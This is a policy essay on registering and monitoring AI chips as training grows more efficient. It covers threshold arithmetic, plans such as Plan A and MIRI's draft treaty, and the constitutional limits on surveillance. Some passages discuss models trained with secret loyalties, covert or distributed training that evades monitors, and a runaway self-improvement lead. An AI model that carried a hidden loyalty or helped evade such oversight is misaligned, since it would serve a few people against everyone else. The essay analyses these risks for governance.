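Suppose Congress wants to supervise the training of any model that could help someone design a biological weapon, and that training such a model takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order made developers report a model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might reach 40 per cent of that in practice, so training the model in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. A rule that imposed monitoring on anyone with that many chips would cover a few very large companies but not the Ohio data centre, which has 10,000.

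If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the dangerous model will need about 4 × 10^23 operations after five years (10^26 ÷ 3^5). If it becomes six times as efficient every year, the model will need about 1.3 × 10^22 (10^26 ÷ 6^5). The table converts these figures into chips for a 100-day training run. The costs are based on a price of about $31,000 a chip, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts 16 H100s at roughly $500,000.

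| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Who could own them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 | $900 million | The largest technology companies |
| Twofold | 3 × 10^24 | 900 | $28 million | Medium-sized cloud companies |
| Threefold | 4 × 10^23 | 120 | $3.7 million | Universities and start-ups |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | $125,000 | Small firms and a few wealthy hobbyists |

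Hardware is also getting cheaper. If the price of compute keeps falling by 30 per cent a year, the $125,000 in the last row will be about $21,000 by then.

Congress could leave the threshold at 29,000 chips, but the rule would soon miss most of the people able to train the model. If Congress lowered the threshold to keep up, the small firm in Ohio, which rents 2,000 chips, would come under the rule without renting another chip or doing anything new. That would take about two and a half years at the threefold rate, or a year and a half at the sixfold rate.

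Supporters of strict controls also argue that the rules would have to cover smaller clusters over time. MIRI accepts that the size of cluster to monitor would have to shrink to a third each year, and warns that eventually "widespread consumer computers would become dangerous". Its draft treaty already covers clusters above 16 H100s. On that schedule, the treaty's limit would fall to about five H100s after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three.

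### How fast is the compute requirement falling?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of roughly two to six a year. MIRI's threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months.

A newer estimate is higher and much less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To measure how much compute alone raises capability, they compared models that the same developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. When a later model did better than expected for its compute, they credited the difference to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability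 falls about sixfold a year.

Only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data for this. The estimated rate was about fourfold a year for one version and about 20-fold for another, and the uncertainty ranged from no improvement to 50-fold. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. At 60-fold a year for five years, one H100 could train the dangerous model in about five minutes. Hardly anyone expects that, so the highest estimates are a poor guide beyond a year or two.

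Small owners may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, and learned to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so much of the apparent progress may have come from larger compute budgets. The evidence relies on extrapolation, but if the finding is right, the threshold would fall more slowly as it approached the size of cluster that a university or small firm owns.

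An average rate is also misleading because progress comes in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who had planned to lower the threshold a little each year might suddenly have to bring thousands more owners under the rules.

### Are AI chips like uranium?

Supporters of chip controls often compare them with controls on uranium, which have lasted for decades without inspectors visiting ordinary homes. dsj, the adviser on export controls, thinks the comparison fails. Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure it goes only to power stations without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose. The same chips could search for a new medicine or train a dangerous model, and inspectors have to look at the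 customers' work to tell which.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) finds one real similarity between AI and nuclear technology: few people control the essential ingredient. Only a few states could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute. But the nuclear industry also has a sharp line between civil and military programmes, which AI lacks.

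Scott Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the chips are easy to tell apart. He prices an H100 at $40,000, so anyone whose computer cost less can be fairly sure it doesn't contain one. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window*.

Alexander is right that few people own these chips, and dsj is right that the chips have many uses. A list of owners can stay short because data-centre chips are expensive and distinctive, but monitoring workloads can't stay as narrow, because one data centre may serve thousands of customers in every kind of business. Alexander's reply should reassure someone with a laptop, but not the small firm in Ohio, whose workloads could be monitored even though it owns no AI chips.

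His reply also assumes that the dangerous work will keep needing data-centre chips. Inspectors can keep looking for roughly the same quantities of uranium because it doesn't become more potent, but a given number of H100s can train a more capable model each year.

### Phones, laptops and scattered computers

According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model (one as capable as the best available) would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. Not even the Chinese government could do that secretly. Ordinary devices are also worse at training than their combined speed suggests, because they have little memory and slow connections.

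Consumer devices could become a problem under the plan if an AI boom greatly increased their production. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s. If it were heading for about twice its present level, governments might impose a cap-and-trade system, limiting the total amount of hardware and letting manufacturers trade permits. They might instead require chips that can't train AI, or cap only the chips that can. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, although buyers might pay a tax on it.

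Training a model as capable as today's best would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of the world's present devices. If efficiency triples every year, that share would fall to between 0.02 and 0.04 per cent after five years, or roughly 2 to 3 million devices if there are about 8 billion now. Criminals have secretly taken over millions of computers before, though using them to send spam is far easier than using them to train a model. Plan A could make this problem worse, because it would publish nearly all AI research, including methods that save compute.

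Redesigning chips to limit their AI performance would be less intrusive than inspections, and it is plausible. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Nvidia has already done this with some of its gaming chips. It also shows that the boundary between gaming and data-centre chips is partly legal. High-end gaming chips needed a licence for export to China but could qualify for an exception because Nvidia had not "designed or marketed" them for data centres. BIS could narrow that exception without any change in the chips. And if every new computer came with limits on AI performance, students and hobbyists could no longer train even harmless models at home.

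A more immediate worry is that developers could spread training over many small clusters of AI chips, each below the threshold. Ordinary training depends on fast links between chips, but newer methods let each site work alone for many steps and then combine its results with the others' over the internet. According to Alexander, the largest successful run of this kind had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips in several places, not phones.

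That is a long way behind, but a group could catch up with today's best models without ever getting more compute. A thousandfold gap closes in a little over six years at a threefold annual gain, or in under four at a sixfold gain. The best models would have improved by then, which matters if the government is trying to keep a lead. It matters much less if today's models, or slightly better ones, are already too dangerous for a small group to have.

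*The Closing Window* first suggests that governments limit the memory in any unmonitored cluster, which would restrict the size of the model each site could hold. If that failed, they could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for traffic that resembles distributed training, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Barnett accepts that lower limits would make tracking more intrusive and that skilled opponents might disguise their traffic. Internet providers would also have to examine the traffic of many customers who own no AI chips in order to find the few who do.

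### Controls on researchers and on finished models

Governments could slow the threshold's fall by restricting the research that lowers it. MIRI's treaty would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It would also limit medium-sized training runs to approved methods. MIRI calls this regrettable but necessary, because developers could otherwise make up for a limit on chips with better algorithms.

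The rules would then reach people who own no registered chips. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Officials would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They are far fewer than the world's laptop owners, but questioning a mathematician about her unpublished ideas is more intrusive than counting a company's chips. The ban would also be hard to keep narrow, because a method that makes medical models cheaper to train may do the same for dangerous ones.

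The rules would also expand if someone trained a dangerous model and its weights leaked. A developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train it, but other people could run a copy on far fewer. *The Closing Window* says the largest open-weight models occupy about a terabyte. Since an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, about 13 could hold such a model, fewer than MIRI's limit of 16. To stop people from using a leaked model, officials would have to monitor clusters that even the strictest current proposal exempts.

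This is why Barnett wants governments to prevent dangerous training instead of trying to contain the results. He argues that early action would impose a relatively small burden and preserve the option of stricter limits later. One of his early measures would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent from large data centres instead. That would keep the register short. But a university that used to own its chips would then rent from a provider that could identify it, watch its usage and cut it off.

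Barnett also admits that nobody knows how far chips can spread before control becomes impossible, and recommends acting early for that reason. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say when the rules are strict enough, so a regulator will find it hard to reject any proposal to lower the threshold slightly.

### Do controls have to keep getting stricter?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use these problems to argue against nonproliferation in general, by which they mean any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making that knowledge easier to use. As training costs fall, monitoring data centres becomes less practical, and governments would need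 "increasingly draconian measures" to keep the restrictions effective.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controlling chips would not be enough to keep dangerous AI abilities out of circulation. Governments did not have to rebuild their system for controlling nuclear weapons every few years, because a bomb still needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, according to the paper, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government would therefore also have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. The paper asks supporters of strong measures to say where they would stop.

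AI still has a physical bottleneck, since the largest models need thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. But that bottleneck protects much better against the first developer to build a dangerous model than against the hundredth. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips a modest intervention, so they mainly object to trying to keep an ability away from everyone.

Their alternative is to make society more resilient. Governments could, for example, help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and require laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Such measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. MIRI doubts that this would be enough, because some attacks may be much cheaper to carry out than to prevent. How far the rules must go depends largely on who is right. A government can let an ability spread to small owners after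 a few years if defences can keep up. Otherwise, it has a reason to keep lowering the threshold, however many people that affects.

American policy so far gives mixed evidence on whether governments will keep tightening their rules or drop those that fail. In November 2026, BIS extended its controls from buying chips to renting them because renting had undermined the original aim, the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But BIS had loosened the rules for selling H200s to China that January, and President Trump had already abolished Biden's reporting requirement for large clusters.

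Alexander partly answers the request to name a limit. He rules out licences for laptops, and Plan A gives a level of production at which governments would consider controls on consumer hardware. MIRI sets a limit of 16 chips today, but by its reasoning that limit would have to fall unless the ban on research worked.

### Which aims would let a register stay narrow?

A government that only wants to watch the largest developers does not need to lower its threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that better algorithms let small developers reach abilities that used to be too expensive, but also let large developers do more with the compute they already have. The developer with the most compute therefore usually reaches a new ability first, and others follow later. By watching the largest developers, officials could learn of a dangerous ability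 before it spreads and use the delay to prepare defences.

The threshold for this purpose would have to rise over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If Congress set the threshold at a number of chips in 2026 and never raised it, more companies would pass it every year as they expanded, and the register would spread without anyone deciding that it should. Congress could avoid this by covering, for example, the 20 largest owners, whatever the size of their clusters.

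This narrower aim means accepting that smaller developers will eventually build the same thing unsupervised. The delay might be about five years for a group with 120 H100s, on the threefold assumption, but only months if a leading company published its model's weights.

Tracing exports needn't involve small domestic owners either. If a smuggler sends 500 chips from Malaysia to China, investigators need to know which chips they were and who bought them. Better algorithms don't change that, so the register would grow only as exports grew.

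But export controls usually also aim to limit what Chinese companies can build, which creates a reason to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency tripled every year, the roughly 750 H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad under BIS's November limit could train a model in 2031 that would take about 180,000 of them today.

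## Would leaving chips unregistered concentrate power more?

Leaving chips unregistered might concentrate power more if the best AI systems become strong enough to let a few people overpower everyone else. A company or a president could prepare for that in secret, and a chip register would make the preparations harder to hide. But a list of owners would not show what the chips were doing. That would require closer monitoring, which a government could abuse. Supporters and critics of chip controls therefore disagree about whose power to fear more, and they compare the controls with different alternatives.

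### How a small group could seize power

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse an order. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would work normally for customers until the person it served gave it orders. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves.

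Forethought, the research group that published the report, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Davidson and colleagues therefore want limits on both companies and governments. They want companies to check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups. They want governments to oversee the leading projects more closely, adopt rules for their own use of AI, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures apply to models and the people who control them, so a register of chips would help only indirectly.

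Private power over AI is already fairly concentrated. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* reports that the leading companies hardly changed in two years: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (which Microsoft backs) and Anthropic (which Amazon and Google back). But power split among six competitors is still far less concentrated than power held by one company that nobody can resist.

If AI systems take over the research that improves AI, a company a few months ahead could improve its models faster than its rivals, so its lead could suddenly start to grow. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns in *Total research transparency would be nice* that "a small initial lead can very quickly blow up into an overwhelming advantage".

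Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes a similar case in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects a race to leave only a few companies with the strongest AI, able to destroy their competitors. If all of them were in one country, that country could destroy its rivals, and would have a reason to do so before they caught up. He also asks how anyone would know if a president had secretly ordered AI systems to be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis.

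### What could a register expose?

Suppose the head of an AI company buys 100,000 H100s through shell companies in six states, to train a model with a secret loyalty. Each purchase looks ordinary, but if the register names the people who really control each buyer, an official can add up the purchases. Officials can also detect hidden chips by checking the register against manufacturers' sales records, which would show if Nvidia had sold 100,000 chips that nobody declared.

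A secret government project is harder to expose, because the government could exempt its own chips. A register can restrain the government only if it includes those chips and someone outside the executive branch, such as Congress, foreign inspectors or the public, can read it.

Some chips would escape any register. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. If the world had 10 million H100s, the other 1 per cent would be 100,000 chips, ten times as many as in the Ohio data centre. Kokotajlo thinks a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects run openly, which would have far more compute.

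The register would also miss a secret project run on properly declared chips. Davidson worries about this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would pause improvements in AI software around 2030 but let companies keep adding chips. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and 100 times more again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes AI improve itself about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, a burst of self-improvement that would have taken a year could take two weeks (5 × 5 = 25 times faster). In 2040 it could take less than a day.

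One cheating project might therefore gain a decisive lead within a week, even with every chip in its registered location. To prevent this, inspectors would have to notice the change in workload almost at once. Davidson also doubts that the threat of mutual shutdown would deter cheating, because if the United States cheated and China carried out the threat, China would probably still lose the race. As a fix, he considers letting AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but that would give enormous power to whoever programmed them.

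Davidson would rather start by limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. A register suits that plan better, because officials could use it to check a limit on new chips, though not the pace of software research. He also fears that Plan A would help China catch up, and that a Chinese victory after the deal collapsed would probably produce a single global dictator. He still sympathises with Plan A, because he thinks it reduces the risk of AI taking over by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

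### Spreading power by publishing research

The AI Futures Project relies more on publication than on the register to spread power. Under its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, anyone could rent compute in a research data centre and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as AI companies' own researchers. Companies would have to publish their code and methods, but not their model weights.

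Other companies could then copy the leader's methods, so nobody would gain much by racing to find new ones. Outsiders could also examine how a company trained its model and look for a hidden loyalty. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on food, which doesn't guarantee that the food is healthy but gives customers more to go on than the maker's word.

The AI Futures Project claims in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that publication would also make it harder for the government to bully companies. Officials can now use export controls to block a model even though the public can't judge whether it is more dangerous than its competitors. This was a problem with the Fable 5 order. If Anthropic and its rivals had published their training methods, independent experts could have compared the models and said whether the order made sense.

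The government could still ignore the experts. When the interviewer asked whether full transparency would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said, "I don't think it's enough." He suggests other measures, including payments to citizens who lose their jobs, honest AI advisers for voters and limits on AI built to persuade people. He claims that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the other plans his team considered, but not necessarily less concentrated than it is today.

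### Would governments be worse than companies?

Séb Krier objects that states have been behind past horrors more often than companies have. That is a good reason not to assume officials are neutral, but it is weaker evidence about companies that own very advanced AI. Companies have usually depended on governments for police, courts and soldiers, and Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that could do much of that work.

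Krier would keep the trial and error that societies have always used, with precautions against a few risks such as engineered diseases. He finds it unimaginative to expect AI to cure cancer but rely on top-down control to govern it. He suggests that "polycentric, competitive, or distributed institutions" might make one global regime less necessary. For example, a customer whose AI company abused its power might be able to go to a rival, a court or another country's regulator.

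The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A is already the competitive option, because it would leave private companies in several countries at the frontier. Krier doubts that forced publication would have this effect, since companies would have less reason to invent anything. He says that calling a cap on AI progress a way to spread the technology is like calling rent control a housing-supply policy. Both sides want many competitors, but they disagree about whether limits on the race would preserve competition or weaken it.

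Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of the plan, expects control over AI to be about as important in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military is now. That is well short of a sudden jump to world domination. If he is right, legislators and competitors have more time to respond as power concentrates, and emergency controls are harder to justify.

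Ngo also thinks the plan pays too little attention to domestic politics. Republicans and Democrats already fear how the other could use technology against them, and a deal that presidents imposed could help one of those presidents consolidate power at home. He would prefer any treaty to build on existing national rules. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this view, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

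The same problem is more severe in China. The AI Futures Project says power would not concentrate there by default, because China is behind in the AI race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this is true only of power over the world's most advanced AI. Within China, AI could give the Communist Party even more control. Spreading AI among more countries doesn't necessarily spread power among the people who live in them.

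### Would those in charge keep the safeguards?

In a comment on 1a3orn's essay about *AI 2040*, Thane makes a more general objection. For any plan that would manage the dangers of AI without concentrating power, Thane argues, there is a nearly identical plan that also gives power to the governments and companies carrying it out. Those governments and companies choose between the plans, and they would prefer the one that gives them power. Thane thinks only Plan S, which would shut down large-scale AI research, can avoid this.

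The argument works only if the people carrying out the plan can still get what they want from it without the safeguard, and if nobody else can make them keep the safeguard. Thane accepts that determined voters might make them keep it, but is very pessimistic about this. Plan A's safeguards differ a good deal on both points.

Zero data retention is the easiest part of the plan to remove. 1a3orn calls it "completely detachable". Governments don't need it to slow down AI, and users can't tell whether a data centre has kept their requests. Unless governments forbid it, competition might give it some protection, because privacy would be one of the few things left to compete on if every company could copy the best methods.

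Published research would be harder to drop quietly, because people would notice when it stopped appearing. It also helps the governments themselves, since thousands of outside experts are more likely than a few overworked auditors to catch the other side cheating.

Even so, the AI Futures Project describes a variant of its plan, called "filtered transparency", that is nearly identical but much less open. Researchers would work behind a security barrier with American and Chinese auditors, and the public might see only redacted reports. Officials would have a legitimate reason to prefer this variant, because secrecy makes it harder for covert projects to steal new methods. The project very roughly estimates that about 67 per cent of new methods would leak under full publication, compared with 47 per cent under the filtered version. One author has said that full publication is not a "load bearing"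 part of the plan.

The two governments would gain most from the change. As a commenter on *AI 2040* points out, if they shared a very efficient method only with each other, either could use it in secret. The auditors might also miss a political bias in American models, or say nothing if their own government had the same bias.

Plan A would protect liberty better without its ban on new open-weight models, since the ban is itself a restriction. One of its authors has said the plan would still work without the ban. Thane's argument suggests that governments would keep the ban anyway, because it leaves people dependent on companies that governments can regulate.

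In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that companies that control the most advanced AI can start to see themselves as its governors, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". Open weights limit power and are the one safeguard here that officials couldn't simply remove later, because neither a company nor a government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But people need hardware to run a downloaded model. If the largest models need about 13 H100s each, a government with a register and remote shutdown could still stop most people from using them.

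Terrorists can keep a downloaded model too. Training a finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute than building a new one from published code, so the AI Futures Project would publish the code but not the weights. One of its authors conceded that lifting the ban would probably lead to engineered pandemics eventually, and hoped that by then better defences would prevent the worst.

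It is less clear whether outsiders need the weights to detect abuse. The AI Futures Project thinks the training code and data reveal more about a hidden agenda than the weights do. A commenter on its response to Krier would choose the weights today, because many existing methods of examining a model need only the weights. The commenter also thought neither side should be very confident. Another commenter suggested releasing some weights to universities and independent researchers. That would let more people check for secret loyalties, but it would not help an ordinary user whose government cut off access.

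### Does the objection apply to every plan?

When 1a3orn warned that governments might drop Plan A's privacy rules, one of the plan's authors replied that the same worry counts against the other plans. The AI Futures Project replied to Thane that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments sharing power, some of them real democracies, would be far better than a single global dictator. In its view, Plan A does about as well as any available plan, except perhaps Plan S.

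The comparison with other plans is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unregulated race is safe. A president could also drop the safeguards around a secret company project, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. Even Plan S has a bad variant, in which governments close everyone's research except their own.

Some monitoring schemes would do more harm than others if officials ignored the privacy rules. With a plain list of chip owners, officials would learn only who owns chips, but with network taps they could read what people ask AI systems. A legislature comparing two schemes should therefore ask what each would let a government do if it kept the monitoring system but dropped the privacy rules.

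Any answer should also account for what would remain if the agreement failed. Friedman cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The Chinese inspectors would presumably leave, but Washington could keep its register and any taps in surviving data centres.

### What evidence would decide it?

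| Who | What they compare chip controls with | What would support their view |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A race between a few secretive companies | The leader pulls further ahead of its rivals |
| Krier | Competing companies and gradual regulation | Rivals keep catching up, and outsiders still discover abuses |
| Ngo | A deal that builds on national rules | AI changes the balance of power slowly |
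| Thane | The same controls without the safeguards | Governments abandon safeguards that limit their own power |

The gap between the best AI company and its followers is the easiest of these to measure. 1a3orn puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. If automated research widened such gaps, the case for controls would become much stronger. But the public could measure the gap only if it knew about the best models, and a company planning a coup would have strong reason to hide its own.

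Researchers could also test whether auditors can find secret loyalties. One team could plant them in some models but not others, then give different groups of auditors the training records, the weights or both. If auditors with the training records nearly always found the loyalties, publication would be a strong safeguard. If they often failed, neither published research nor a register would offer much protection against the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe.

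The evidence already partly supports Thane on whether governments keep their promises, since the IRS gave immigration officials addresses that the law did not allow it to share. The courts' response also shows that outsiders can sometimes enforce a safeguard.

A public register of the largest chip owners, including the government, could supply some of the missing evidence. If one company's share of the world's chips rose from a tenth to a half, everyone could see it, without anyone monitoring what the company's customers were doing.

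## What would constitutions and courts prevent?

American courts would probably uphold a register of chip owners, location checks on exported chips and a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. They would be more likely to stop officials from reading customers' work without a warrant or shutting down chips without a hearing. Claims of national security could weaken both protections, and courts can't act on an abuse until someone discovers it and sues.

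### The list of owners and the inspectors

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but Congress can make businesses keep records and report some of them. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash transactions to the Treasury. The owner of the Ohio data centre would only have to report its own hardware, so a challenge to a plain register would almost certainly fail. Two of the justices who upheld the banking law warned that much broader reporting might go too far because financial records can reveal a person's associations and beliefs, but a list of H100s reveals little about either.

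Inspections are harder to justify. Officials usually need a warrant to enter business premises without the owner's consent. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), they can get one for a regulatory inspection without suspecting a crime, by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. A BIS appointee who wanted to count a political donor's chips every month would have to explain that choice to a judge.

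The appointee could inspect data centres without a warrant if they counted as a "closely regulated" industry. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police inspect a junkyard without a warrant because people who enter such a business should expect little privacy. Such inspections are lawful only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and needs warrantless inspections to do it. The law must also limit when, where and what officials inspect.

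In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had applied this exception to only four industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no great danger to the public. The government would argue that running a data centre able to train a dangerous model does pose such a danger.

*Patel* is also the closest precedent for a log of chip rentals. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details in a register and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule because owners had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register.

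Congress could therefore probably require the Ohio company to log its tenants, as long as the company could object before handing over the log. But the right to object would belong to the company, not to the small firm renting its chips. It would also be of little use if the law made the company report every rental to the federal government automatically, because officials could then search their own copy of the records.

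The Constitution forbids officials to punish a company for supporting their political opponents, but courts presume that officials act properly. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), criminal defendants who allege selective prosecution can obtain the government's records only after producing some evidence that similar people were not charged. A chip owner who alleged political harassment would probably face similar difficulty.

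### Does a chip's location deserve privacy?

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get a week of a suspect's phone-location records. It extended that protection to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In that case, police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones near the bank. Google logged each phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

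The government argued that it needed no warrant for two hours of records that users had chosen to share with Google. Six justices disagreed, and five of them joined the main opinion, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The majority reasoned that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people don't really share their private information with a company just by using their phones normally. The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

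A check that shows roughly where a data centre's chips are would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge, because it doesn't reveal people's personal movements, such as visits to a psychiatrist. It would be especially likely to survive as a condition of export, since Congress could forbid the export altogether. Foreign companies that hold the chips abroad generally can't invoke the Fourth Amendment.

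Location checks on chips in private homes would raise a stronger constitutional objection. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that using a tracking beeper to learn whether an object is inside a home is a search. Chip monitoring could raise the same issue if its threshold fell far enough to cover a hobbyist's computer.

### Customers' names

The main obstacle to privacy for cloud customers is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. *Chatrie* distinguished those cases without overruling them.

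In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) applies these rules to cloud computing. Lu concludes that the government can probably collect customers' names, payment details and records of how much compute they used, because providers already keep these for ordinary business reasons. In January 2024, BIS proposed a similar rule that would have made American cloud companies report details of foreign customers who trained certain large models, including their addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

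The newspaper's contractor might do better under the First Amendment. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. California said it needed the names to investigate fraud but had hardly used them for that, and the Court held that collecting them from every charity was too broad. A universal log of chip rentals might fail for the same reason if it exposed who worked for newspapers or campaign groups, though the government would reply that renting computers is ordinary commerce.

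Officials also can't force a private company to censor for them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. If the Commerce Secretary threatened the Ohio company's export licences unless it dropped the newspaper's contractor, the contractor could rely on that case. But it would need proof of the threat and might not get compensation. An appeals court later held that the New York regulator was immune from damages.

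### What customers compute

The government would have much more trouble justifying access to training data, models or conversations. Lu argues that customers can reasonably expect privacy for encrypted work in the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which shields data even from the provider while chips are processing it. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy because it resembles writing in a language the police can't read, but Lu answers that an encryption key works more like a lock.

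*Chatrie* makes that dispute less important. The U.S. Supreme Court protected location records even though Google could read them, and compared them to emails, documents and photographs stored on Google's servers. A customer's training data looks more like a stored document than a telephone number. A log that records only the size of each job and whether it is training or inference would probably remain unprotected, but a log that named every project over several years would be easier to challenge.

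Constitutional protection for people's requests to AI systems is less certain. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chatrie* makes that position harder to defend, but the justices did not consider web searches or conversations with an AI.

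A government might try to get around the warrant rule by having cloud companies search their customers' files. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply when a company searches those files for its own reasons. American law requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but not to search for them, so several appeals courts have treated companies' voluntary scans as private searches. Lu thinks a rule requiring providers to inspect training data would be different, because the companies would be acting as government agents.

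Courts do not always require a warrant when a company has scanned files voluntarily. Two federal appeals courts have required one before officials open a file that software flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others have not, including the one that covers Ohio. That court relied on a finding that Google's software reliably matched files to known illegal images. Courts should not place the same trust in software that only estimates whether a training run is dangerous.

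Contracts could also weaken a customer's claim. Some courts have held that people who accept a company's terms of service consent to the searches those terms describe, while others say that a company's right to look doesn't give police the same right. The three largest cloud companies don't currently state in their terms that they will monitor customers' content for the police. Congress could require them to add such a clause, and customers would then have to argue that consent means little when every provider demands it.

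Network taps like those Plan A proposes would raise the clearest objection, since the Supreme Court has treated wiretapping as a search since 1967. The government would probably reply that checking compliance with a treaty isn't police work. Courts sometimes allow searches without individual suspicion when the purpose isn't ordinary policing, as with checkpoints for drunk drivers. But in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected checkpoints whose main purpose was to find drugs. On that reasoning, a tap that detected only hidden training might be constitutional, but an official would still need a warrant to use it to look for a leaker's name.

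The newspaper would first have to show that it had standing to sue, though. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. Victims of a secret search of a network tap would face the same problem.

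### Can the government order a back door?

A rule that required monitoring of encrypted work might force cloud companies to build hidden access to it. Lu argues that forcing them to do so would violate the First Amendment, which limits laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. She accepts that the government can require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The government could therefore require a cloud company to report that a customer used a certain number of chips for 100 days. The company would have a much stronger objection if it had to judge whether the customer's model might help with cyberattacks, because that is an opinion, and the company may be unable to see the model.

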